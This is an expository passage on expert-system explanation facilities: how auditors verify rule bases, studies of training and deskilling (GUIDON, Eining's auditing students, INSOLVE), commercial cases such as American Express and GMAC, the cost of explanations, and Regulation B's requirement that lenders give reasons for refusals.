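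### What an auditor looks for

Builders are badly placed to judge their own rule base, and in some firms an outsider has to do it. O'Leary's report for accountants lists the systems that most need an audit, including those that affect a firm's financial statements, such as a program that helps a bank decide whom to lend to. One of his reasons is what he calls downward delegation, in which an expert system lets junior staff make decisions that senior staff used to make. Junior staff have neither the knowledge to recognise a strange rule nor the authority to change it. A clerk at the loan desk might refer low-debt applicants for a fortnight without suspecting that R1 is at fault.

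O'Leary divides the auditor's work into verification and validation. In verification, the auditor checks whether the rules are correct, complete and consistent, as with the coverage table. In validation, the auditor assesses the quality of the decisions by comparing them with those of human experts or by having an expert inspect the rules. Comparing the advice alone doesn't show how the system reached it, so an auditor who also wants to know the reasons for a judgement uses the explanation facility as part of the audit.

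Explanations do not cover everything in an expert system. O'Leary estimates that usually less than a tenth of a system's knowledge doesn't fit its rule format, and builders put that part into separate programs. These programs need their own tests, and someone could easily hide something in them. An auditor who reads only traces could miss them entirely, just as a physician could not use WHY and HOW to examine the code that chose MYCIN's drugs.

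Auditors also have to check that the rules they examined are the rules in use. In 1992, users often built their own systems on personal computers and copied them freely, so correcting one copy left the others wrong. O'Leary suggests giving users a version they can run but not edit, making one named person responsible for changes, and keeping a control total. The auditor calculates this total by multiplying each rule's number by a figure in the rule and adding the results. For the limits of 0.40, 12 and 2 in R1, R2 and R5, the total is 0.40 + 24 + 10 = 34.40. If somebody changes R1's limit to 0.04, the total drops to 34.04. Two changes can cancel out, for instance if R2's limit falls to 7 and R5's rises to 4, so a modern checksum of the whole rule file is safer.

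The audit team needs someone who knows the subject and someone who knows the software. O'Leary mentions an expert on dams who was thought to have withheld knowledge from a system's developers. The developers had only a textbook understanding of dams, so they could not assess what the expert had given them.

Full explanations also carry a risk. If a system picks which transactions to audit, anyone who can read its rules can learn how to avoid selection. Some shells of the period could instead show users a prepared explanation that did not reveal the rules. Such an explanation is useless for finding a faulty rule, so auditors and builders should keep access to the full trace even where ordinary users don't have it.

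### Learning from overrides

Between audits, the system's daily users can supply evidence about its rules. When officers record a reason for each override, the lender can sort the reasons by rule. Suppose R3 referred 200 applicants in a quarter, and in 30 of these cases an officer set R1 aside. If 22 of the 30 notes mention a debt that was nearly paid off, the lender has good grounds to exclude debts with only a few instalments left from the calculation in R1. It can then test the revised rule on the 200 cases before using it. One override would not justify the change, since the officer might have been wrong.

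The log should include the cases in which the system gave no advice, along with what the officer did. In the loan system, grouping these cases by the four gaps in the table would soon show which gaps affect enough applicants to need a new rule first.

Override logs are biased, though, because officers seldom question advice that looks normal. A rule that wrongly approves people is less likely to appear in the log than one that wrongly refers them, because a senior officer reviews the referred cases. Full checks on a random share of approvals help correct this bias, provided the lender enters the results in the same log.

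## Using explanations to train staff on the job

Officers can spot a bad rule only if they know enough about lending to doubt it, and new staff usually don't. The explanation facility may help teach them. Suppose a trainee handles 200 applications with the lender's five rules and reads the explanation beside each piece of advice. She sees repeatedly that debt payments above 0.40 of income count as heavy, and that a new job matters less when somebody has guaranteed the loan. If all goes well, she will soon reach the same answers unaided, without a senior officer having to stop work to teach her.

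Trainees could also fail to learn from the system. If it does the reasoning while a trainee types in figures and copies out the result, she may be no better at judging a loan after 200 applications than on her first day. Eining (1987), in *The Impact of an Expert System as a Decision Aid on Learning*, quotes a similar warning from J. G. Baab about auditors who set allowances. Baab wrote that auditors gain judgement by thinking an allowance through 50 times, not by pressing a button 50 times.

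This second outcome, deskilling, happens when a person loses a skill through lack of use, or never gains it because a system does the work. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain how this happens. In *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) write that experienced users rely on a system when the problem is hard, when they know the system well and when it works through a problem much as they would. Novices rely on it whatever the conditions, because they cannot do the task without it.

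If that reliance also keeps novices from gaining experience, a firm may eventually have nobody left who can work without the system or tell when it is wrong. Sutton and colleagues mention a travel agent who was training an AI system to do much of her job. She felt safe because of what she had learned in 30 years, such as how to book an early breakfast at Disney World so that a family could photograph their children at the castle before the crowds came. A new agent who starts work alongside the system has no obvious way to learn such things.

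### What GUIDON's students could not learn from the rules

Clancey built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules, because MYCIN's explanations were an inefficient way to learn. *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* (Clancey, 1979) calls MYCIN a passive teacher because it explained only what the user asked about. A student would have had to ask an exhaustive series of questions to uncover all its lines of reasoning.

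GUIDON put the student in the consultant's place. MYCIN first solved the case and recorded its work. The student received a short description of the patient with laboratory reports, and had to ask for any other relevant facts, such as whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. GUIDON compared the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same facts. The teaching was judged a success if the student could apply MYCIN's methods to a new and difficult case, asking for the relevant facts and drawing the right conclusions.

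A typical case used about 90 of MYCIN's 450 rules, far too many to discuss. GUIDON therefore had about 200 tutoring rules for choosing what to present and when to offer a hint or set a quiz. Clancey kept these separate from the medical rules, so the same tutoring rules could be used with other expert systems. When he replaced MYCIN's rules with those of SACON, a structural engineering adviser, he had a working tutorial in about an hour.

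GUIDON also estimated what the student knew. In one session, a student named three organisms, including *Pseudomonas*. Several MYCIN rules pointed to *Pseudomonas*, but those about the white-cell count and hospital infections also pointed to *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student had not named. So GUIDON inferred that the student was thinking of the patient's burns.

This kind of inference treats the student's knowledge as a smaller copy of MYCIN's. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes the session that showed Clancey the problem with this approach. The student suggested *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis, and gave the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that an age of 34 was not evidence for this organism. Yet MYCIN had a rule that linked ages from 15 to 55 with *Neisseria*. The rule had other conditions, and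 MYCIN had not yet evaluated them all, so GUIDON judged the student to be wrong. It would also have rejected any other reason, because MYCIN had not yet reached a conclusion about the organism.

The student had probably suspected meningitis from a few early signs and then thought of organisms common at that age. MYCIN considered organisms only at the end and could not work from an early suspicion.

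A loan tutor built the same way would make the same mistake. Suppose a trainee hears that the applicant has been in her job for 8 months and suggests that a senior officer may need to see the case. R2 also requires that there is no guarantor, and R3 also requires a high debt burden. Because the engine has not yet established either condition, the tutor would reply that 8 months in the job is no reason for a referral. A trainee who believed this would abandon a correct idea.

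Imitating MYCIN would not have helped the student either, since the order of its questions depended largely on how the team had happened to number the rules. Clancey writes that the explanation facility could do surprisingly little for a student. He concluded that rules were a good basis for a tutor but not enough, and the work that followed led to NEOMYCIN. His conclusions, drawn from dialogues and from studying the rules, explain why a trace is hard to learn from but are not measurements of how much students learned.

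### Performance with the system and without it

To measure learning, trainers have to test trainees without the system. A trainee who gets 18 out of 20 loans right with the system on the screen may have learned a great deal or copied its answers.

Several comparisons suggest that people who perform well with a system can perform poorly without it. *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* (Arnold, Collier and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2008 experiment by McCall, Arnold and Sutton. Novices who learned a task with a knowledge management system, a computerised store of guidance, did better than novices with paper materials while they had the system, but significantly worse after the researchers removed it.

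*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) gives a milder account of the same experiment, in which the system led people to develop a different kind of knowledge and did not hinder them from learning facts and rules. Two of the people who ran the experiment also worked on the harsher account, so the harsher account is probably the better guide to the scores. The disagreement still matters to trainers, because a trainee's scores may fall on one kind of test and hold steady on another.

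Comparisons of working auditors give similar results. In a 2008 study by Dowling, Leech and Moroney, auditors with about six years' experience identified business risks without their usual software. Those from firms with restrictive systems, which dictate the steps of an audit, did worse than those from firms with looser ones. Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared two firms and found no difference on two simple tasks, but on two complex tasks the auditors from the firm with more formal methods did significantly worse. However, the auditors were not randomly assigned to their firms, and firms that choose strict software may also recruit and train differently.

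Bauer and colleagues avoided that problem by running an online experiment in which participants solved a series of logic puzzles for money. One group received predictions from a machine-learning system for the first half, and then the predictions stopped without warning. A comparison group solved the same puzzles without help. Results from the second half showed that the group given predictions had learned less. How much less depended on how blindly people had trusted the predictions, and Bauer and colleagues suggest telling users plainly that such a system makes mistakes.

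The predictions came without reasons, so this experiment gives grounds for caution about unexplained advice, but it did not test explanations. Its results also may not apply to a job that takes years to learn, because the puzzle took only minutes.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of automated accounting work, concludes that workers and managers can both fail to notice skill erosion. In another case study, by Dowling and Leech, new auditors felt that their firm's system made them far more knowledgeable than they would have been without it, while experienced colleagues found that it kept them from using their own knowledge to decide where to concentrate. A trainee's confidence therefore can't replace a test of what they have learned.

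### Eining's auditing students

To find out what explanations add, a researcher has to give the same system to two groups, with explanations for only one. Eining did this with 191 accounting students at Oklahoma State University, who stood in for newly hired auditors. The students read descriptions of a factory's payroll procedures and rated its internal controls, the checks that guard against error and fraud, from 0 to 100. An audit manager with eight years' experience had already rated every case, and Eining scored the students by how close their ratings were to the manager's.

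The students met once a week for five weeks. In the first session they rated five cases unaided. In the next three they rated 24 more. One group had no aid, a second used a checklist questionnaire, a third used an expert system built from the manager's ratings, and a fourth used the same system with an extra screen that showed the rules behind its answer. Everyone saw the manager's rating after entering their own. In the last session Eining took away all the aids without warning, and the students rated the original five cases again in a different order.

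| Training | Students | Average error in last session (points) | Change in error since first session | Minutes per case in last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 48 | 23.7 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Questionnaire | 47 | 23.8 | +0.9 | 2.3 |
| Expert system without explanations | 50 | 19.7 | −4.6 | 2.1 |
| Expert system with explanations | 46 | 19.7 | −3.2 | 2.2 |

When working without an expert system, the students who had trained with one were more accurate than the others. This is evidence against deskilling, at least after three hours of use. The manager's ratings alone cannot explain the gain, because every student saw them. Working through the system's questions probably helped by drawing attention to particular facts in a particular order.

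The explanations made no significant difference. Students had to press a key to see them, and Eining could not record whether anyone did. The explanations showed a tidied version of the path through the rules but gave no reasons for the rules themselves. Adding reasons to the manager's rating did not help significantly either. Half the students saw the rating with a statement of the main weakness in each case, and the others saw the rating alone. Their final errors were 21.4 and 22.1 points respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

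The gain from the expert system also looks smaller on closer inspection. The manager had rated the five test cases 70, 40, 65, 30 and 25. A student who answered 50 every time would have missed by 20, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, an average of 18, which is a smaller error than any group in the table had. Students who had trained with the expert system also agreed less with one another, with an average correlation between two students' ratings of about 0.1, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 in the other groups. If they had all absorbed one manager's way of telling strong controls from weak ones, their ratings should have risen and fallen together. Their ratings moved closer to his, but it is doubtful how much of his judgement they had picked up.

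Later experiments did little better. Sutton and colleagues review attempts to pass on knowledge through explanations, including their own, and report only modest success and in some cases no significant improvement. According to Bauer and colleagues, one of these experiments, published by Smedley and Sutton in 2007, found that people's gains depended heavily on what they knew at the start, and that "intentional learners" reached relatively high levels of knowledge. A lender can expect explanations to teach more to a trainee who is trying to learn than to one who is trying to clear a queue.

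### Three days of insolvency cases

Arnold and colleagues tried to design a system that would not deskill its users. They studied insolvency work, in which an accountant takes over a company in financial trouble and decides whether to close it, sell it or return it to financial health. In about half of cases, the accountant is responsible for any losses the company makes in the meantime. The 67 trainees who finished the study came from accounting firms across Australia and were on average 25 years old, with 21 months of insolvency experience. They practised decisions that staff do not normally make before their fifth year.

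They used INSOLVE, an expert system that 27 insolvency specialists had helped to build and 17 others had checked. The cases were real ones, with filmed re-enactments of client interviews and disguised copies of the original documents. The trainees began with two cases without INSOLVE and then, after a tutorial, worked through six harder ones with it. At most stages of a case, a trainee went through the same routine:

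1. Make a recommendation.
2. Enter the facts into INSOLVE and read its advice.
3. Revise the recommendation if necessary and write down the reasons for it.
4. Read what the manager of the real case decided, and why.

Arnold and colleagues showed some trainees the 25 facts that bear on a company's survival in alphabetical order, and showed others a map of the same facts that grouped related ones together, as experts do. They also varied the explanations, which some trainees could open themselves and others saw automatically. The automatic explanations gave definitions until the middle of the second day, then the rules behind each piece of advice, and on the third morning INSOLVE's overall strategy.

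The sequence came from the psychologist John Anderson's theory of learning. People first collect definitions, rules and examples, and with practice they turn these into direct links between a situation and an action. Those links look much like R1 to R5, but on this theory a trainee can form them only by practicing with what she has read.

To measure learning, the researchers had each trainee arrange the 25 facts on a blank screen before and after the course, placing those that seemed related close together. A program converted the distances into a network of links, which the researchers compared with a network made the same way from 14 experts. The comparison gives a score called closeness, which runs from 0 to 1. The usual calculation divides, for each fact, the number of links that the two networks share by the number that appear in either, then averages the results over all the facts.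 For example, if a trainee links cash flow to sales, debt and management, and the experts link it to debt and suppliers, they share one link out of four, so cash flow scores 0.25.

The experts' maps agreed with one another at 0.588, and researchers treat anything above 0.300 as strong agreement. The next table gives the trainees' results, with starting scores calculated from the final scores and the changes.

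| Screen | Explanations | Trainees | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | On request | 12 | .212 | .197 | −.015 |
| Alphabetical | Automatic | 20 | .230 | .248 | +.018 |
| Expert map | On request | 13 | .248 | .272 | +.024 |
| Expert map | Automatic | 22 | .238 | .274 | +.036 |

The expert map had the clearer effect, with a p-value of 0.01. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the change in design did nothing. The p-value for automatic explanations was 0.10, which fits a one-tailed test, one that counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction, would give about 0.20. Most researchers would want 0.05 or less before they called the effect of automatic explanations established.

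The explanations also seem to have mattered only on the poorer screen, the alphabetical list. They were associated with a final score .051 higher among trainees with that list, but only .002 higher among those with the expert map. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the map and the explanations together may have overloaded people. This difference between the screens could be due to chance (p = 0.15), and much of it depends on 12 trainees whose scores fell during the course.

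Those 12 may have differed from the others from the start. Each three-day course used only one version of the system, and firms sent their staff to whichever course suited them, so the researchers could not assign people at random. The trainees with the alphabetical list and optional explanations began with the lowest scores, and nearly half of the final gap between .197 and .272 existed before anyone had seen INSOLVE. The analysis adjusts for starting scores, but it cannot adjust for one course attracting, by chance, keener people or more staff from one good firm.

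These results show how people arrange facts on a screen, not whether they make good decisions. According to Arnold and colleagues, earlier research links such maps to later performance. On the last afternoon, the trainees returned to their first two cases without INSOLVE, and many remarked on how easy the cases had become. But they had already seen these cases two days earlier, and the reported results include only the map scores.

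The study also did not test the routine, because every group followed it. The 12 trainees with the plainest version of INSOLVE committed to an answer, wrote down their reasons and read the manager's view, but their maps moved no closer to the experts'. The automatic version showed explanations both unasked and in sequence, so the results don't separate the benefits of the two. The sequence also left out justifications, which INSOLVE offered on request.

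These figures come from an October 2018 draft. The article was published in 2023 as *Can knowledge based systems be designed to counteract deskilling effects?* in the *International Journal of Accounting Information Systems*. The published abstract reports that both the screen and the automatic explanations had a positive effect on trainees' knowledge, whereas the draft's abstract described the effect as significant.

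Few studies have examined how knowledge passes from such systems to their users, according to Jarijch's *Impact of Process Mining Tools on Process Analysis*, a doctoral plan presented at a conference in 2025. Jarijch plans to measure the skills of auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms before and after the firm introduces a tool that automates part of their work. The group is small, and the project had no results on learning when the plan was presented.

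### A training procedure for the loan desk

A lender can build a training scheme from this research, though some of its steps rest on much better evidence than others.

| Step | At the loan desk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test the trainee before she uses the system | She decides 20 past applications on paper | Without a starting score, nobody can measure a change; Eining and Arnold and colleagues both took one |
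| Arrange the screen as experienced officers think | Income and debts together, job and guarantor together, payment record apart | The best support of any design step (p = 0.01), but without random assignment |
| Require her decision and her reason before the advice appears | She types "refer" and a sentence | No test as a training method; people who have committed to an answer follow wrong advice less often |
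| Show the explanation without being asked | It opens beside the advice | Weak support (p = 0.10); optional explanations did nothing for Eining's students |
| Move from definitions to rules to the order of work | A new kind of explanation every few weeks | No separate test; it formed part of the automatic explanations in the insolvency study |
| Add the reason for each rule | She reads the record attached to R1 | No test in the training experiments; Clancey's work with GUIDON is the argument for it |
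| Test her again without the system | She decides 20 new applications on paper | Strong grounds: scores with a system can hide what people have failed to learn |

In a trainee's first weeks, the explanation beside the applicant's case would define "debt payment" and "guarantor." Later it would show the rules that sent the case to a senior officer, and after that, the order in which the system asked its questions. By then the trainee should be able to predict which rule will fire, and the system can require her prediction before showing the answer.

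Requiring trainees to enter their own decision before they see the system's is the only step that records what they would have done alone. If a trainee typed "approve" for 30 applicants whom the system referred, and 25 of those applicants had new jobs, her supervisor knows to teach her next how the rules treat new jobs. The requirement slows work, at least for a while, and a manager may be tempted to drop it first because it takes time on every application and no trial has tested it.

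The scheme should include the reason for each rule, because trainees otherwise learn the rules with all their faults. A trainee who has learned only R1 will apply it to very high earners as strictly as to anyone else, and she will have no basis for deciding cases that no rule covers. The final test should include both kinds of case. During training, a supervisor could also include a few pieces of wrong advice and point out the errors afterwards, so that trainees know the system can fail.

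If the trainee agrees with a panel of senior officers on 9 of the 20 applications before training, 11 afterwards, and 18 when she has the system, then the system raises her score by about seven applications. It is uncertain whether she has learned anything, because a score near half on 20 cases can easily vary by two in either direction. Ten trainees would decide 200 applications in each test, and an overall rise from 45 to 55 per cent would be hard to attribute to chance.

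A lender that trains ten people a year could also fill a gap in the research at little cost. It would randomly assign five trainees to see the explanations automatically and five to see them only on request, keep everything else the same, and compare their scores on the test they take without the system. One year's group would be too small to settle the question, but results from several years might be enough.

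## What explanation facilities have been worth commercially

Companies that used expert systems in the 1980s reported savings in the millions, but only for whole systems. If a bank halves the time its officers spend on each loan, some of the gain comes from the advice, some from having all the data on one screen, and some perhaps from the explanations. To find out how much the explanations contribute, the bank would have to run the same system with and without them and compare the financial results. Experimenters such as Eining compared systems in this way but measured accuracy rather than profit, and none of the companies discussed below published such a comparison.

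In an invented example, a lender handles 10,000 applications a year, and its system gives wrong advice on 100 of them. Officers catch 40 of these mistakes without explanations and 50 with them, and each one they miss costs 2,000, so the explanations save 20,000 a year. If officers spend an extra minute reading on every application, that takes 167 hours, or about 6,700 at 40 an hour. This leaves 13,300 before the cost of writing the explanations. The result depends heavily on the rise from 40 to 50, and several of the experiments with wrong advice found no such rise.

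### What doctors asked for

The best-known evidence of demand comes from medicine. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981), 146 physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table gives seven of these demands.

| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
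| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| make tests and therapies more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians put explanation first, ahead of saving money, and did not insist on a system that never made mistakes. These answers are consistent, because someone who expects occasional mistakes needs a way to spot them.

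The ratings show what physicians wanted but not whether they would pay for it, since nobody had to choose between a cheaper system without explanations and a more expensive one with them. Nearly half the physicians had no experience of computers, so many were rating something they had never tried. The sample also leaned towards physicians interested in the subject, since 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing and only 61 of the 149 others who received the questionnaire returned it. This bias matters less than it might, because Teach and Shortliffe found that different groups of physicians made much the same demands.

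### The market surveys and their authors

Most of the figures on the market came from people who made their living in it. Hayes-Roth worked at Teknowledge, which sold tools for building expert systems and built systems for clients. His *Knowledge-Based Expert Systems* estimated that in 1984 the United States had 70 prototypes under development, 15 systems being deployed and 10 under maintenance. In a calculation he considered typical, a company may gain over a million dollars a year if it handles thousands of transactions and better performance is worth more than £100 on each. At £100 each and 1984 exchange rates, a million dollars requires about 7,500 transactions a year, which is plausible for credit reviews but not for drilling oil wells. Hayes-Roth treated the ability to explain as one of the characteristics of an expert system and did not estimate its value separately.

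Butler Cox's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987) drew on broader evidence. Butler Cox, a London consultancy that provided research to corporate members, interviewed 24 suppliers and 58 organisations, most of which were using expert systems or planning to. Of the 104 members who answered a questionnaire, 13 per cent had a system in operation, 62 per cent had one at the pilot, experimental or development stage, 15 per cent were considering one, and 10 per cent had done nothing. Suppliers claimed 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of them.

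Butler Cox did not include explanation among its five headings for the benefits of expert systems, which covered things such as making experts more productive and solving problems too complex for ordinary programs. The closest benefit was a side effect of writing rules down. People who built a system to interpret Britain's welfare rules found anomalies in the statutes themselves. Butler Cox sold advice and urged its readers to act before competitors did, but it conceded that only a few systems had yet brought substantial benefits. It also warned that many of the "consultants" in the field had hardware or software to sell.

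The independent consultants d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins were more cautious in *Expert systems in UK business*. They approached 15 British organisations, including several consultancies and software houses, and chose those most likely to have interesting experience, so the survey was not meant to be representative. Even among these, the most experienced had only 8 to 12 systems in operation, and some well-known organisations had yet to deliver one.

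In interviews, practitioners said that readable reasoning had become more important for the experts who supplied and checked the rules. Some computing departments did not want users to follow the system's inferences. This suggests that much of the return on an explanation facility came during building and testing, when faults were cheapest to fix, and would have been hidden in the general cost of development.

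d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins also found that companies became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them an advantage over competitors. The published cases may therefore leave out some of the most valuable systems. They probably leave out most of the failures too, since few companies advertise those.

### American Express

American Express set no fixed spending limit on its charge cards, so its staff had to judge unusual purchases while a shop waited on the telephone. According to Butler Cox, 300 authorisers at four sites did this work, often consulting up to 13 databases. Authorizer's Assistant, built with the software company Inference, gathered the data and recommended whether to approve each purchase. Kingston (1989) reports in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that it was right on 96.5 per cent of transactions in validation tests, against an average of 85 per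 cent for the authorisers.

The system also had a screen that combined a trace with a justification by listing the conclusions behind its assessment, each with a short statement of the company policy that justified it. The 96.5 per cent figure measures the system's own decisions, so the screen contributed nothing to it. Such a screen could help an authoriser take account of facts the system could not consider. Kingston gives the example of a cardholder who says that it is winter and his wife has had a baby prematurely. An authoriser who can see which facts the system used can tell that this is not among them. Nobody published a count of how often that changed a decision.

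Later reports put the savings much higher. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the system was doing the work of 700 authorisers by the early 1990s, and estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. Some of the savings must have come from transactions that the system settled without involving an authoriser, so its explanations could not have contributed to them.

American Express later built a second system for staff who review risky accounts. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) reports that a case that had taken an average of 22 computer transactions could now take one. The system applied each state's debt collection laws and wrote scripts for staff to follow when they spoke to cardholders, which the company regarded as continuous training. The paper lists shorter training among the benefits but gives no figure. Dzierzanowski and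 Lawson worked for American Express, and Hestenes worked for Inference, which sold the software.

### Digital, Coopers & Lybrand and Elf

XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out complete VAX configurations, produced the most quoted saving of the period. Hayes-Roth put it at $10 million a year. Butler Cox reports that by 1987 Digital itself estimated the saving at $15 million a year, against about $1.5 million a year to keep the system running. The saving came from getting orders right, since mistakes delayed deliveries. Customers could combine some 60,000 components, and Digital had already failed to solve the problem with conventional software. Kukich's explanation program belonged to XSEL, XCON's companion, and no part of the $15 million is attributed to that program.

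ExperTAX let general accounting staff at Coopers & Lybrand handle simple tax questions that had been taking up most of the tax experts' time. It cost about $1 million to develop, and the firm built its own software for handling questionnaires. By 1987 most of the firm's American offices were using ExperTAX. Butler Cox credits it with saving experts' time and making branches interpret the law in the same way. Junior staff advising on tax could clearly use a note on why a question matters, but the reported benefits would have been much the same if they had just answered the questions and passed on the result.

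The evidence is even weaker for SECOFOR, the French oil company Elf-Aquitaine's adviser on drilling. Hayes-Roth reports that Elf expected a drilling adviser to cut its total drilling costs by more than one per cent. This was a forecast made before the system was in the field, and the saving would have come from drilling with fewer problems. Any value in teaching drilling staff would have to be measured separately.

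British Telecom offers a better example of training. Its apprentices repaired faulty office telephones under supervision, which took up experts' time. The company built a 270-rule system to guide the repairs. This took less than ten days of one expert's time and 14 weeks of work by an engineer who had never built an expert system. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins print the company's own description, in which it calls the system a very good training aid and reports that one non-expert engineer could repair the circuit boards without consulting the experts. He was using the system, and the company gave no results for anyone working without it.

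### The company that wrote its own explanations

General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) lent car dealers money to buy inventory and reviewed each dealer's finances at least once a year. *ANALYST* (Hutson, 1989) describes the system that GMAC installed in 230 branches to help about 400 credit analysts with nearly 20,000 reviews a year. Many new analysts had no education in accounting or finance. They learned the procedures quickly but often overlooked signs that a dealer was in trouble.

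ANALYST ran on Teknowledge's S.1 software, which came with an explanation facility. GMAC considered it inadequate for its staff and wrote its own text. Whenever the system asked a question, an analyst could choose from eight kinds of explanation:

- help with the question, in three levels of detail;
- the accounting theory involved;
- the answers that the system would accept;
- the purpose of the current step;
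- how the consultation had reached that step;
- definitions of business terms;
- GMAC's manuals;
- the formula behind a calculation, with the dealer's own figures filled in.

Repeated requests about the purpose of a step moved up to more general explanations, much as repeated WHY commands did in MYCIN.

GMAC expected to gain at least $2 million a year, or about $100 per review. It listed four sources: halving the time per review, less work on internal audits, fewer losses from dealers who defaulted, and dropping a costly training course it had planned. Explanations plausibly contributed to the savings on training and audits, but Hutson does not divide the $2 million among the four sources. The abstract gives an estimated saving of 55,000 hours a year, or about 2¾ hours per review. Reviews had taken six to seven hours, so this saving is closer to two-fifths of the time than to the half that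 GMAC listed.

Analysts had completed 12,000 reviews with the system when Hutson wrote. They needed about three weeks to understand it well, and then trusted it enough to ask questions about its logic. Most branches in a survey said it was saving measurable time, though the full financial effect was still some months away. Hutson was reporting on his own company's project, but GMAC's decision to replace a working facility with a better one is more persuasive than survey opinions, because GMAC spent money on the improvement.

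### What explanations cost

GMAC also had to keep its texts up to date. The system's developers limited how much each task in the knowledge base did, so that an explanation of the task would make sense to an analyst. Kukich, too, had to add several hundred rules to explain XSEL's reasoning.

Suppose the lender in the invented example has 500 rules and needs two hours to write and check the reason for each one. At 40 an hour, that costs 40,000. If a fifth of the rules change each year, upkeep costs another 8,000 a year. The explanations were saving 13,300 a year, which leaves 5,300 after upkeep, so the lender takes about seven and a half years to recover the initial 40,000. A plain trace worded by templates is much cheaper. On these figures, the lender should start with the trace, then write reasons only for the rules that officers question most often.

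Estimates of the cost of the rules themselves vary with the size of the system. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that a typical project took between three months and two years of one person's time, excluding maintenance. Digital spent far more on XCON, but Butler Cox reports that only a fifth of the annual upkeep, about $300,000, went on the expert system. The rest went on the work around it, such as links to other systems. In 2001, the head of the company that had grown out of Inference claimed that five people maintained Authorizer's Assistant, where a system of its size would usually need 30 or 40. For *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (2001), Hernandez checked with American Express, and the director in charge of the system confirmed that it had run continuously since 1988 on its original rule base. The core had grown to over 3,000 rules and the whole system to about 35,000. Hernandez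 ran a business-rules consultancy, so he, like the company head, stood to benefit from a favourable account.

A lender that keeps readable rules may also give up accuracy. *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, a 2018 Harvard student essay, cites an interview with Ash Gupta, the company's head of global credit risk. Gupta said that models trained on more than $1 trillion of annual transactions were far more accurate at detecting fraud than the hand-written rules of the 1980s and 1990s. The company could also retrain them on new data faster than people could revise rules. He did not say how much more accurate the models were, and his comparison concerned fraud, only part of what Authorizer's Assistant handled.

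American Express still wanted reasons for its decisions, and Gupta said that the company had to be able to tell customers exactly why it was taking an action. The Harvard essay also describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a program searched for informative patterns in spending, such as how much a customer spends in coffee shops on Friday mornings. Using these patterns cut wrongly blocked legitimate transactions by up to 54 per cent and still gave reasons that a person could understand. Companies can therefore sometimes get explanations without giving up accuracy, although a pattern that shows why a transaction looked unusual does not fully explain how a model weighed it.

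### Can the most valuable knowledge be written as rules?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the trade-off between explainability and capability cannot be avoided. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could describe everything a large language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system. But expert systems have proved weaker than language models, so no such set of rules can exist, and whatever makes the models better must lie in what rules cannot capture.

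Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a master butcher in an ancient Chinese text, the *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. These quantities all affect one another continuously. Cheng concludes that rules fail here because of their form, and that adding more of them would not help.

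The expert systems that proved weaker than language models had only as many rules as people managed to write, which was thousands or tens of thousands. A set of rules that fully described a language model would be vastly larger, and the record of the small systems doesn't show what it could do. The history supports a more modest claim, that people cannot write and maintain enough rules to match a language model across everything it does. That limit matters to a business planning to replace its models with hand-written rules.

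Knowledge that people can write down can still be valuable. XCON's rules saved Digital $15 million a year. A lender's limit of 0.40 is useful partly because a committee chose it and can change it, and because an officer can tell an applicant what it is. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of language models remain useful for science and safety, and objects only to the hope of a complete explanation.

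*Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) argues that people can judge whether an opaque model's argument is logical and rests on evidence without knowing which neurons were active. A credit committee judges a colleague's memo the same way. This is reasonable for a manager who wants ideas or a second opinion, but not for an applicant who has been refused a loan, because a sound argument for the refusal may not be the reason the model refused it. When a lender needs the actual reason, it can let rules make the decision and use the language model only to translate, as Bogliolo did with Prolog.

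### Where the law requires reasons

Legal duties affect what an explanation facility is worth, because a lender that must give reasons has to pay to produce them somehow. In the United States, a lender covered by Regulation B can either give specific reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. A statement that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered, which is close to Moore and Paris's fidelity requirement.

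The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If a rule like R1 led to the refusal, the notice can simply state "excessive obligations in relation to income", a phrase from the regulation's sample form. A trace therefore supplies nearly everything the notice needs. The record of why the committee chose 0.40 does not help the lender comply, so its cost has to be justified by its use in training and checking.

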